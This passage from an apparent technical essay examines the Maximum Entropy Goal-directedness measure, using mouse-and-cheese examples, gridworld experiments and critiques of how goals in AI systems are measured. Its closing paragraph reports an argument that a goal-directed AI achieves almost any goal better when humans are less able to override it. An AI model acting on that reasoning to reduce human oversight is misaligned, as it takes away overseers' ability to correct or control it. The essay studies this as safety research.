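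Leaving out the true target makes the score misleadingly low. The always-left mouse with a nest scores 0 if the modeller considers only cheese. This could easily happen with the language model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The agent picked it up in only 17% of runs, but 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one passed a key, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. A modeller who considers only the goal square as a target would treat both paths as equally good and count the agent's preference for one of them as noise.

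The score also depends on how finely the modeller divides up the variables. Suppose the mouse faces four doors, with brie behind one, cheddar behind another and nothing behind the other two, and always takes the brie. If the target is whether it gets any cheese, two doors are equally good and the score is log(4/2) = 0.69. If the target is which food it gets, only one door is best and the score is log 4 = 1.39. Splitting an outcome into finer ones can never lower the score, because any function of the coarse outcome is also a function of the fine one. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the related philosophical question of whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger.

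Dividing up the decisions is riskier because it changes what counts as random. Suppose the modeller records only two options, the brie door and any other door. A mouse that picks among the four doors at random takes the brie door 25% of the time, but a uniform guess over the two recorded options would give that door 50%. The same behaviour therefore scores 0 with four options and 0.13 with two, and in the second case the best-fitting β is negative, as if the mouse disliked brie.

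### Goals that lie far in the future

A system's real target may be months away, and a modeller can't wait for it. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that helps with this. Take some near variables and some far ones, with the system's decisions in neither group. The near variables *screen off* the far ones if they block every path in the causal diagram between the decisions and the far variables (a condition known as d-separation). In that case

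MEG toward the far variables ≤ MEG toward the near variables

To prove it, take any utility function over the far outcomes t, and give each near outcome s the average utility of what follows it:

U_near(s) = Σ_t P(t | s) · U_far(t)

Because the near outcomes screen off the far ones from the policy, P(t | s) is the same for every policy. Averaging over near outcomes, and then over the far outcomes that follow them, is the same as averaging over far outcomes directly, so each policy has the same expected utility under both utility functions. At each level of expected utility, the same policies tie and the same one is the most random, so both functions give the same score. Since every far goal has a near goal with the same score, the maximum over near goals can't be lower than the maximum over far goals.

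Suppose a mouse survives the week with probability 0.9 if it eats today and 0.5 if it doesn't, and survival has utility 1 and death 0. The equivalent utilities for today's outcomes are 0.9 for eating and 0.5 for not eating. These express the same preference as wanting cheese, so the 80% mouse also scores 0.19 toward survival, and the role of chance in survival doesn't lower its score. The score is higher for earlier variables than for later ones when the earlier variables distinguish between outcomes that have the same later effects. For example, if brie and cheddar are equally nourishing, the brie-loving mouse scores 1.39 toward which food it gets but only 0.69 toward surviving.

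MacDermott and colleagues call these near goals *pseudo-terminal*. The agent wants the near outcome only for what it leads to, but it wants the same one in all circumstances, so it behaves as if it wanted that outcome for its own sake. Most intermediate steps aren't pseudo-terminal. The mouse's position lies between its move and the cheese, yet the mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 toward the cheese and 0 toward its position, because it wants to be on the left only when the cheese is there. Position alone doesn't screen off the outcome from the move, because the cheese's side influences both. Adding the side to the near variables blocks that path.

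For a similar reason, the near variables must not include the decisions. If they did, P(t | s) could depend on the policy, and the proof would fail. For example, given that a mouse has gone left, the probability that it has found cheese is 1 if it follows the cheese and ½ if it flips a coin.

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that any agent with a goal for next week must also appear to have one for tomorrow, so a modeller can find evidence of a goal without waiting for the distant future. This holds if the agent's decisions affect next week only through the variables used to describe tomorrow. For a mouse that buries cheese today and digs it up on Friday, a record of what it has eaten by tomorrow isn't enough, but a record that includes where the cheese is buried may be. The calculation must also leave out decisions the agent makes after tomorrow, since they affect next week without passing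 through tomorrow. A more complete description of tomorrow is more likely to meet the condition, but it is also more likely to reveal today's actions, which makes a high score toward tomorrow easy to get. The theorem doesn't hold in reverse, since a mouse that cares about tomorrow's cheese may not care about next week at all.

### Excluding actions or penalising complexity

MacDermott and colleagues exclude the system's actions from the targets so that a utility function can't simply copy the policy. They mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative.

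If rewards that depend on anything besides the state are excluded, most policies are not exactly soft-optimal for any remaining reward. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward can make a given policy exactly soft-optimal only if a system of equations has a solution. The system has one equation for each pair of state and action but only one unknown for each state. A grid of 100 squares with four moves gives 400 equations in 100 unknowns. A quarter of the equations hold trivially, which still leaves three for every unknown.

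This protection depends on adding up rewards state by state, as MacDermott and colleagues do in their MDPs. A utility function over the whole sequence of states can reward many more kinds of behaviour, because successive squares usually reveal the move between them. In the always-left mouse example, the first state is the cheese's side and the second is whether the mouse got the cheese. If each state has its own utility and the two are added, the mouse scores 0, because no choice of utilities rewards going left. It scores 0.69 if one function covers both states jointly.

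Exclusion also assumes that goals concern outcomes. A person who refuses to lie whatever the consequences has a goal that concerns actions, as does a dancer who cares about the steps. The score could miss such goals entirely.

Orseau and colleagues penalize complexity in the most general version of their method, giving each utility function a prior weight that halves with every extra bit in its description. This assumes that the goals worth attributing are short to describe, and it requires choosing a language to describe them in. The penalty also doesn't rule out the goal "be on the left" for a mouse that always goes left, since that goal is about as short as "get the cheese".

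A penalty on goals alone also loses its effect as observations accumulate. In Orseau and colleagues' grid, specifying one of the 4²⁴ deterministic rules takes 48 bits, or 33 nats. Each correctly predicted move among four gains 1.39 nats over a uniform guess, so an agent description that copies the rule offsets its penalty after 24 moves. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by also penalising descriptions of the system as a device, so that merely copying the rule gives the agent description no advantage. The two penalties then have to be balanced. For a variant that penalises devices for computing time but doesn't penalise agents for planning, they warn that "everything may look like an agent" and suggest, for example, doubling the penalty on goals. Doubling is reasonable, but another modeller could choose a different factor and get different verdicts.

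### Rich classes and short records

The scores so far assume that the modeller knows the policy. If the modeller has only a record of some trajectories, choosing the best β on that record inflates the estimate a little, and a rich class of utility functions inflates it much more. Suppose a mouse flips a coin to go left or right in each of 20 mazes of different colours, and the class allows a separate value for being on the left in each maze. The true score is 0, but after one run through the mazes, some function in the class fits all 20 moves perfectly, and the estimate is 20 × 0.69 = 13.9 nats, the maximum. A class with a single value for being on the left in every maze gives only about 0.5 nats on average.

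For longer records, each adjustable number in the class adds roughly 1/(2n) nats to this mouse's estimated score after n runs. With 100 runs, the rich class still gives the mouse a score of about 0.1 nats, and the simple class gives it about 0.005. The search picks the function that does best on the record, so it fits accidents as well as any real regularities, and a richer class can fit more accidents.

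Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how badly a reward fitted to n recorded trajectories predicts new behaviour. They compare its average loss over all the trajectories the policy could produce with that of the best reward in the class. For rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, they prove a bound on the difference that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas earlier bounds shrank in proportion to 1/√n. The proof doesn't cover neural networks that learn their own features.

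A simple precaution is to fit the utility function and β on some of the trajectories and compute the score on the rest. On average, this underestimates the score, because no fitted function can predict new behaviour better than the best function in the class. For the coin-flipping mouse, the estimate would be zero or below. Testing on held-out trajectories does not detect a utility function that copies the policy through targets that reveal the actions, because such a function predicts new trajectories as well as the old ones.

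## Computing the measure, and what it found in gridworlds

Computing MEG requires finding the soft-optimal policy that best predicts the system. A formula is enough for a single move, but for several moves MacDermott and colleagues use an algorithm that alternates between planning and adjusting β.

### The algorithm for a known goal

The algorithm takes an MDP, a utility function and an observed policy. It starts from any β and repeats four steps:

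1. Work backwards from the last move to find the soft value of every move in every state (*soft value iteration*).
2. Turn these values into the soft-optimal policy for the present β, an operation called the *softmax*. This is the predicted policy.
3. Subtract the expected utility of the predicted policy from that of the observed policy. The difference is the gradient, the slope of predictive accuracy in β.
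4. Add the gradient, times a small learning rate, to β.

When β settles, the predicted policy gives the score.

Suppose a mouse makes two moves, each one square left or right, and there is cheese two squares to its right. Ending on the cheese is worth 1 and ending anywhere else is worth 0. The mouse goes right with probability 0.8 at each move, so it gets the cheese 64% of the time.

When β = ln 4, exp(β) is 4. If the first move was to the right, then on the last move going right is worth 1 and going left is worth 0. The softmax weights are 4 and 1, so the predicted mouse goes right with probability 0.8. The soft value of this square is log(4 + 1)/log 4 = 1.16. (It can exceed 1 because soft value includes a bonus for randomness.) If the first move was to the left, the cheese is out of reach, so both moves are worth 0 and the soft value is log 2/log 4 = 0.5. For the first move, right and left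 therefore have soft values of 1.16 and 0.5, which give weights of 5 and 2, so the predicted mouse goes right with probability 5/7. It gets the cheese with probability 5/7 × 4/5 = 0.57. The real mouse gets it with probability 0.64, so the gradient is 0.64 − 0.57 = 0.07 and β should rise.

Starting from β = 0 with a learning rate of 1, the search moves through β = 0.39, 0.70 and 0.94 and eventually settles at 1.67. At this value, the predicted mouse goes right with probability 0.76 on the first move and 0.84 on the second, so it also succeeds 64% of the time. The score is 0.34 nats out of a possible 1.39.

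In this example, the soft-optimal policy gives each pair of moves a probability proportional to exp(β × utility). Only one of the four possible pairs reaches the cheese, so the chance of success at β = ln 4 is 4/(4 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.57. Gleave and Toyer show that this shortcut works whenever the outcome of every move is certain. When outcomes depend on chance, it brings back the bias towards risky moves, and soft value iteration is needed.

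### Why there is only one peak

Gradient ascent can get stuck on a minor peak, but not here, because accuracy is a concave function of β. Accuracy equals β·u − F(β), where u is the observed policy's expected utility, and F can also be written as

F(β) = max over all policies of [ β × expected utility + entropy ]

For any one policy, the bracket is a straight line in β whose slope is the policy's expected utility. F is the maximum of these lines, so it can only bend upwards, and β·u − F(β) can only bend downwards. The highest line at each β belongs to the soft-optimal policy, so the gradient of β·u − F(β) is the difference between two expected utilities, u and the soft-optimal policy's.

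If the observed policy is optimal and not all policies do equally well, the best β is infinite. Every soft-optimal policy with a finite β does slightly worse than the observed one, so the gradient stays positive and β keeps growing. The score still converges. For the one-move mouse that always gets the cheese, the gain over a uniform guess rises from 0.57 nats at β = 1 to 0.675 at β = 2 and 0.691 at β = 3, approaching a limit of 0.693. For a policy that does as badly as possible, β goes to minus infinity in the same way.

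When each move has only one possible outcome, the rule log(n/k) for tied moves also gives an optimal policy's score over several moves, with n now the number of possible sequences and k the number of optimal ones. Over several moves, the limiting policy favours the best moves that leave more optimal continuations open. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as an even choice among the best moves, which is right for a single move but not generally for several.

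### Searching for the goal as well

When the goal is unknown, the algorithm has to adjust the utility function too. MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network that takes a state and returns its utility. At each round they update β as before and move the network's parameters θ in the direction

E_observed[ ∇U ] − E_predicted[ ∇U ]

where ∇U is the gradient of total utility with respect to θ. (The published pseudocode computes the new θ from β instead of from the old θ, which must be a misprint.) The rule is easiest to understand if the network is replaced by a table with one number per square. If the observed agent visits a square twice per episode on average and the predicted agent visits it once, the update raises that square's utility, and the next predicted agent goes there more often. The search stops changing the table when both agents visit every square equally often.

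The problem is still concave when the utilities are stored in a table. Multiplying all the utilities by some number has the same effect as multiplying β by it, so one can fix β at 1 and adjust only the table. Expected utility is linear in the table's entries, so the argument about straight lines applies again. With a neural network, utility isn't linear in the parameters, and the search may stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest, so its result is only a lower bound.

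### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms on a laptop in small experiments published in 2024. The environment, CliffWorld, is a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than its chosen move would. Each step earns +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. The utility network had one hidden layer of 256 units.

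The first experiment gradually worsened an optimal agent's performance by replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. Scores are in nats, and those for an unknown utility are averages over several runs of the search.

| Share of random actions | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
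| 60% | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should, but with 10% random actions the agent scores about ten times as high for the best utility function the network found as for the reward it was built to pursue. A likely reason is that this agent's mistakes don't depend on how much reward they lose. A soft-optimal policy makes a mistake less often the more reward it loses, while this agent steps the wrong way as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. Such steps lower its expected reward, and the known-utility score depends only on that. The network can find a utility function under which the same steps lose less utility.

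Even so, 2.4 nats is surprisingly low. In the second experiment, an optimal agent with one goal square scored 37.8. If the agent has four moves, each step can add at most 1.39 nats, so a score of 37.8 requires an episode of at least 28 steps. If the first experiment used episodes of the same length, a policy that differs from random by less than 0.1 nats per step would earn as much as an agent that makes the best move over 90% of the time. The cliff may be that punishing, the settings may have differed, or the search may have stopped early. The paper doesn't report expected rewards, which would help settle this.

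The known-utility score also rises slightly at the bottom of the table, from 0.001 to 0.008. The search for a known goal involves no randomness, so this isn't sampling noise. A mostly random agent with a slight pull towards the goal may do worse than a completely random one, because it spends more time near the cliff. Its score would then pass through zero, rise a little with a negative β, and return to zero at 100% random actions.

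### A wider goal

The second experiment used optimal agents and varied the goal region, which ran for one to four squares along the top row and down the last column.

| Length of the goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-utility score drops by more than half as the goal region grows from length 1 to length 3, because more policies do well with a larger goal. The unknown-utility score hardly changes. MacDermott and colleagues explain this by looking at where the agents spend their time. Even when the goal region is four squares long, the agent consistently heads for the nearest part of it, so it also does very well on a narrower utility function that rewards only those nearer squares. That function gives a higher score because fewer policies do well on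 it.

This is reasonable as a measure of evidence, but the result is awkward to interpret as a description of the agent's goal. The agent was optimal for the wide goal, but the best-scoring hypothesis is a narrow one. The agent has no reason to visit the farther goal squares, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it would value them.

At length 1, the known-utility score is higher than the unknown-utility score, which should be impossible in theory. The environment's reward depends only on the agent's square, so it is one of the utility functions over states, and the maximum over all of them must be at least its score of 37.8. The search failed to find a function that good. Scores also vary far more between runs at this length than at any other, which suggests that some runs stopped at poor solutions. Every run gives a valid lower bound, so the highest result is more informative than the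 average. The known reward's score is a lower bound too. The other unknown-utility scores may also be several nats too low, so the small differences among them mean little. With only 40 squares, a table of utilities would have avoided the local maxima.

The known-utility series isn't monotone either, since it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the region grows from 3 to 4 squares. MacDermott and colleagues say only that the score falls as the task becomes easier. But the theory allows the score to rise when the goal grows, because a new goal square can break a tie. Suppose a mouse can make two moves left or right, and gets 1 point for each step that ends on a square with cheese. With cheese two squares away on both sides, two of the four possible sequences are optimal, and an optimal mouse scores log(4/2) = 0.69. Now add cheese one square to the left. Going left twice is then the only optimal sequence,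 and the score rises to log 4 = 1.39. Something similar may have happened in CliffWorld, though an unfinished search at length 3 would also produce a dip.

### What the computation needs

The algorithms work without a causal diagram, but they require running other policies in the environment and recording the target variables. This is because the gradient includes the expected utility of the predicted policy, which the system itself never followed. For example, someone with only a log of what a recommender showed its users can't tell how those users would have reacted to other recommendations. A simulator could estimate their reactions, but any errors in it would carry over into the score. Both algorithms also assume that the agent sees the full state, so they don't cover the mouse that can smell the cheese but doesn't know where it is.

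The other limitation is computing time. Soft value iteration goes through every state at every step, and the search repeats this for every update of β or θ. This is easy with 40 squares. A maze of 225 squares where the cheese may be on any square has 50,625 states, and adding ten doors that can each be open or shut brings the total to about 52 million. MacDermott and colleagues expect the exact method to become intractable in large problems and suggest estimating soft values from samples instead. This gives only an approximate lower bound, because an approximate policy may not be soft-optimal for any utility function in the class and so may predict the system better than any policy the definition allows.

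Inverse reinforcement learning gives some reason for optimism, since it uses nearly the same gradients. Gleave and Toyer note that methods based on maximum causal entropy have learned rewards in gridworlds from pixels and in simulated continuous control tasks. But those methods succeed if the learned reward leads to good behaviour. MEG requires accurate probabilities for the moves, so an approximation good enough to copy a skill could still give the wrong score.

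Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the computation becomes intractable when agents influence each other. They imagine two mice that smell the cheese, observe each other's decisions and move at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal graph contains a loop and the usual product of probabilities no longer works. Game theory can handle such cases by finding equilibria, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

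This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to model both mice as strategists, but less so for someone who only wants to score one of them. If each mouse sees only the other's previous move, the graph has no loop. The modeller can then treat the second mouse's policy, including how it reacts to the first, as a fixed part of the environment and run the ordinary algorithm on a larger set of states. The resulting score holds only for that policy of the second mouse.

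### Attempts to go further

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger computation of MEG or an extension of its algorithms. Researchers who wanted to measure goal-directedness in bigger systems have used other methods. Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for an easier alternative because rigorous definitions are so hard to compute.

MacDermott and colleagues proposed, as a next step, measuring a neural network's goal-directedness toward utility functions of its hidden states (the numbers it computes between input and output). If a simple function of these states predicted the network's behaviour, that would suggest the network represents its goal internally.

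The proposal seems workable for a network that sees only the present state. The network's hidden states are a fixed function of that state, so any utility function over the hidden states is also one over states, and using hidden states can't raise the score. The proposal is harder to apply to a network with memory. A language model's hidden states carry information about the text it has already written, so a flexible enough utility function could reward the model's past actions and give the model a high score whatever it does.

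*Measuring Goal-Directedness* had four authors, and one of them, Tom Everitt, turned to a different measure for language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* objects that earlier measures, including MEG, often equate goal-directedness with task performance and ignore differences in capability. Its own score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

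The difficult part is estimating what a model would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. In one task, the model can take noisy measurements of some blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The researchers ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. If the simulated agent's towers average 16.8 cm and the real model's average 16.4 cm, the model scores (16.4 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.78.

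Most of the eight Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in the spring of 2025 fell short of a full score. A common failing was taking fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. This method avoids soft value iteration, but it works only for tasks that can be split into subtasks and tested separately.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* is the later work closest to the hidden-state proposal. It cites MEG but doesn't compute it. Instead, the researchers ran behavioural tests and trained *probes*, small classifiers used to extract information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map.

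The known-utility algorithm would take little compute in these grids, since the largest has only 225 squares. Determining the agent's policy would be harder. After reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, even if it might have chosen a different move on another run. The researchers therefore estimated the policy by counting how often each move occurred over ten runs per grid. Many squares would get only a few visits, and with a flexible class of utility functions, so few observations could inflate the score considerably.

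## Whether the score describes the system or the observer's model

MEG averages a prediction's accuracy over only the situations that a policy leads to, so what the system would have done elsewhere doesn't affect its score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can therefore get arbitrarily different scores, for example if they differ only in a first move that leads them to different situations.

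Suppose two mice each choose between two rooms. In either room, a mouse then comes to ten pieces of cheese in turn, each on its left or its right with equal probability. Both mice would always go to the cheese in room A and pick a side at random in room B, but one always enters room A and the other always enters room B. If utility is the number of pieces eaten, the first mouse scores 6.9 nats and the second scores 0. With a hundred pieces per room, the scores would be 69 and 0. The second mouse would do as well as the first in room A, but it never goes there. If an experimenter picks the room by flipping a coin, both mice score 1.3.

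A goal that only correlates with the real one causes a related problem. Suppose a mouse goes towards anything yellow 80% of the time, and the only yellow thing it meets is cheese. "It wants cheese" and "it wants something yellow" make the same predictions, so both score 0.19. To separate them, an experimenter could put white cheese on one side and a yellow sponge on the other. The mouse would then get the cheese only 20% of the time, but the cheese hypothesis would still score 0.19, because a system that avoids a goal scores the same as one that pursues it.

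To avoid this, the experimenter can choose the sponge's side independently of the cheese's, so that the mouse gets the cheese half the time and the cheese hypothesis scores 0. Alternatively, the observer can keep the old prediction instead of refitting β. When the sponge and cheese are on opposite sides, an observer who still expects the mouse to go to the cheese with probability 0.8 does 0.64 nats per move worse than a uniform guess, while the yellow hypothesis still does 0.19 nats better.

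### Whether behaviour adapts

The online reviewer of MEG objected that the measure isn't causal, giving the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to seal a water bottle. One can test whether the fit is an accident by changing the size of the opening and seeing whether the rock adapts.

MEG can give this rock the maximum score. If the modeller treats the rock's size as a choice among four sizes, only one of which fits, the rock scores log 4 = 1.39 for the goal of keeping the water in. If the bottles instead have openings of all four sizes, equally often, the rock seals one bottle in four, as a rock of random size would, and scores 0.

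Kenton and colleagues build this kind of change into their definition of an agent. In their main example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It has a 75% chance of ending up on the side it chooses, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, but the mouse can't see it before choosing. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%, so the mouse goes right. Suppose the experimenter then puts the cheese on the left in 90% of rounds and gives the mouse enough rounds to learn this. If the mouse switches to going left, its behaviour depends on what its moves lead to.

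*Mechanism variables* represent the things that can change in such a test: how slippery the ice is, where the cheese usually is, and the mouse's own rule for choosing. The algorithm changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records whether the mouse's rule changes in response. Two further experiments show why it does. In the first, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it eats. A mouse that wants cheese then stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it valued its position only as a means of getting cheese. In the second, the mouse's moves no longer affect its position. It then stops adapting to where the cheese usually is, which shows that it had adapted because of what its moves would achieve.

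An observer can't learn any of this from undisturbed behaviour. A mouse that always goes right out of habit also gets the cheese 70% of the time. Both mice score 0.69 toward the cheese because going right is the only optimal move. The observer can tell them apart only by moving the cheese.

The drawback is that the result is only yes or no. The algorithm checks whether the mouse's rule changes at all, so a mouse whose chance of going left rises from 50% to 51% passes, as does one that switches completely. The proof that the algorithm finds the right agents doesn't cover the first mouse, because it assumes that agents always choose optimally. The result also depends on whether the system includes the process that created it. A policy that was trained by reward (reinforcement learning) and no longer learns would generally behave the same way if its actions had different effects, so it fails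 the test, although the training process passes. MEG can give such frozen policies high scores, such as 37.8 nats for the optimal agent in CliffWorld.

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that nothing defines what makes a variable a mechanism. Their mouse example has the same causal structure as the mouse on ice, but none of its variables are labelled as mechanisms. The algorithm finds an agent only in the labelled version, while MEG gives both versions the same score. Kenton and colleagues do offer a criterion for repeated trials, which is that a change to a mechanism lasts for all the rounds, so the mouse can learn about it, while a change to an ordinary variable affects a single round, when it is too late for the mouse to learn about it.

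MEG can also detect adaptation if the model includes whatever changes as a variable. If the cheese's usual side varies between blocks of rounds and the modeller includes that side as a variable, a mouse that has learned the usual side in each block scores 0.69 per move, and the mouse that always goes right scores 0. Much of the difference between the two approaches therefore comes from what the modeller allows to vary.

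A language model agent blurs the line between mechanisms and ordinary variables, because it can adapt to a new situation by reading about it, without retraining. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the prompt explained what keys and doors do. The agent fetched the key in all 100 runs when a locked door blocked the path to the goal, and in 17% of runs when there was no door. It mostly adapted to what the key was useful for, but a yes-or-no answer about whether it adapted would leave out the 17%. The researchers also mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. They found no statistically significant change in any of their behavioural metrics. This is evidence against other goals, such as heading for a particular corner, but not against goals that move with the goal square.

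MacDermott and colleagues regard the failure to generalise to new situations as MEG's main drawback, and suggest computing it under interventions. They left this to future work, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have done it. The modeller would have to decide how much weight to give each altered situation. For example, the two mice with different rooms both score 1.3 if the experimenter puts them in room A half the time, but 4.9 if the experimenter does so 90% of the time. The modeller would also have to decide whether β may change between situations, since refitting it can rescue a wrong hypothesis, as it did for the mouse that likes yellow things.

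A mouse that goes the wrong way might want something other than cheese, or it might be mistaken about where the cheese is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between an agent's model of the world and the actual world strictly limit what can be inferred about its goals from its behaviour.

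### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Two of their examples, the grid without cheese and the black hole, support this conclusion less than they claim, because MEG is zero in both. MEG is also zero for their stone that craves cheese but can't move, since there is nothing to predict when a system has only one option.

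These examples still show that a score of zero is ambiguous, since the system may be indifferent to the goal or may have had no opportunity to pursue it. The obvious remedy is to report the actual score alongside the highest score that any behaviour could get. If that maximum is zero, the actual score is no evidence of whether the system is indifferent.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or only claim it for later. If a goal can be described by a list of conditions, adding another condition makes it a different goal. For example, winning a tennis match is a different goal from winning it by a certain margin.

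MEG can settle some of these questions. In the four-door example, the mouse that always takes the brie scores twice as high when MEG is measured for which food it gets as when it is measured for whether it gets any cheese. A mouse that takes brie and cheddar equally often scores 0.69 on both measures. Distinguishing between the cheeses improves predictions for the first mouse but not for the second, which is a good reason to say that only the first mouse prefers brie.

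But this works only for differences that are present in the environment. If all the cheese is brie, the two descriptions score the same. An experimenter can add cheddar, then another piece of brie, then a piece that the mouse can eat only tomorrow, but the list of possible conditions never ends. So Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no measurement can specify a goal completely, but that doesn't make the distinctions it can detect subjective.

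Rajcic and Søgaard's last example is the two mice that watch each other. Apart from the problem of computing time, they argue that a single-agent causal influence diagram can't represent this case, because it assumes that other agents' decisions don't affect the agent's utility. The formal definition doesn't need that assumption, since the modeller can treat the second mouse's policy as part of the environment.

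However, this means that a tiny error in the observer's model of the environment can change the score from the lowest possible to the highest. Suppose two mice can each go left or right. There is cheese on both sides, but if they go to the same side, they fight and neither eats. The first mouse always goes right. If the second always goes left, the first scores 0.69 toward eating, the highest possible score. If the second flips a coin, the first behaves the same way but scores 0, because it would eat half the time whatever it did. If the second goes left just 51% of the time, the first scores 0.69 again, because going right is then its only optimal move.

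Holding the second mouse's policy fixed also hides any influence the first mouse has on that policy. The first mouse might always go right so that the second learns to go left. Or it might move away from the cheese as a bluff, and Rajcic and Søgaard note that the second mouse then has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just bad at picking up scents. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm also has trouble with such cases. It fails to detect an agent that can affect its utility only by influencing another agent's choices, and it wrongly identifies a human and a robot with a shared goal as a single agent.

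Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the system would remove the observer's choices, because very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because a linear network's weights fully determine how it sorts every point. If the two groups of networks behave differently, the difference must be in the weights, and the classifiers failed to find it. Other researchers have had more success using a network's activity rather than its weights, as with the probes that recovered a language model agent's rough map of its grid.

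Rajcic and Søgaard make a more general argument, starting from Dennett's own position. If a system has goals insofar as attributing them helps predict it, then several attributions can be equally valid, each in its own context. A score then describes the fit between a system and a modelling framework rather than a property of the system.

A follower of Dennett can accept this and still hold that the fit is objective. Once the modeller has chosen the variables, the options and the candidate goals, the score depends on what the system does and not on anyone's opinion of it. New trials can show that a prediction was wrong. A mouse that flips a coin between two moves scores 0 for every possible set of targets. The always-left mouse scores 0 or 0.69 depending on the targets, and these scores are consistent because assuming that the mouse wants to be on the left helps predict its moves, while assuming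 that it wants cheese doesn't.

This answer works only if a goal is nothing more than a pattern that helps prediction. MacDermott and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about that. They start from Dennett, who thought there was no further fact to find, but they also call the score evidence of a goal-directedness that may exist without it, and they distinguish "true" goals from spurious ones. The two views are compatible if a true goal is one that continues to predict the system's behaviour when circumstances change. The score in a single environment is then a fact about the system in that environment, and a claim about the system's goals in general requires scores from many environments.

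Rajcic and Søgaard are still open to using such measures as practical tools, if researchers state the assumptions prominently and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

### Agency relative to a frame

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) separates the observer's contribution from the system's. How the system and its environment behave is a physical matter that experiments can test. The goal is a set of good states that the observer chooses. For a robot, this set may come from the designer's specification, and for an organism, it may stand in for a biologist's hypothesis about its evolutionary history. Another observer might attribute different norms and beliefs to the same system. (Measures based on survival leave a similar choice, since someone has to say what counts as continuing to exist.)

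In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to agency as a whole. They use a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a prior choice, such as where to draw the boundary. Together these choices make up a reference frame.

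Kenton and colleagues point out that which variables their test labels as decisions or utilities depends on which variables the model includes. In their example of a mouse on ice, if the model leaves out the cheese, the test labels the mouse's position as its utility. *Actor-critic* learning, in which one component of a program chooses actions and another estimates how good they are, comes out as two agents in a detailed model and one agent in a coarser model, and both descriptions are accurate.

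For goals, Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. An observer could say that this is its goal, so some principle is needed to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. They list maximum entropy as one principle that researchers have tried. As for adaptation, a fixed policy responds differently to different inputs but always gives the same response to the same input. Whether it adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation, which is also why MEG and the test of Kenton and colleagues can disagree about fixed policies.

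Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but they show only that an observer has to choose. Some choices may still be better than others, and following Dennett, they suggest predictive power as a possible principle for selecting frames. They also acknowledge that they have neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim.

A quantity can be real even if it depends on a frame. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, and physicists have an exact rule for converting it from one frame to another. MEG has a few partial rules of this kind. Rescaling the utilities leaves the score unchanged, and adding target variables never lowers it. But MEG has no general rule for converting a score when the modeller changes the environment or divides up the system's options differently, so comparing scores across such changes is risky.

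Some researchers now use or discuss MEG while accepting that it is relative. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites MEG and Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to it, and responds by comparing the agent's moves with both the real grid and the agent's internal map. A move that looks like a mistake on the real grid may make sense on the agent's map.

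In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable AI system with a settled goal can generally achieve that goal better if humans are less likely to override the system, almost whatever the goal is. Clark cites MEG to support the claim that researchers can define and quantify goal-directedness, but grants that a high score shows only that behaviour fits maximising some function, not that the function is the agent's own. This limitation hardly affects Clark's argument, which is meant to work for nearly any function.

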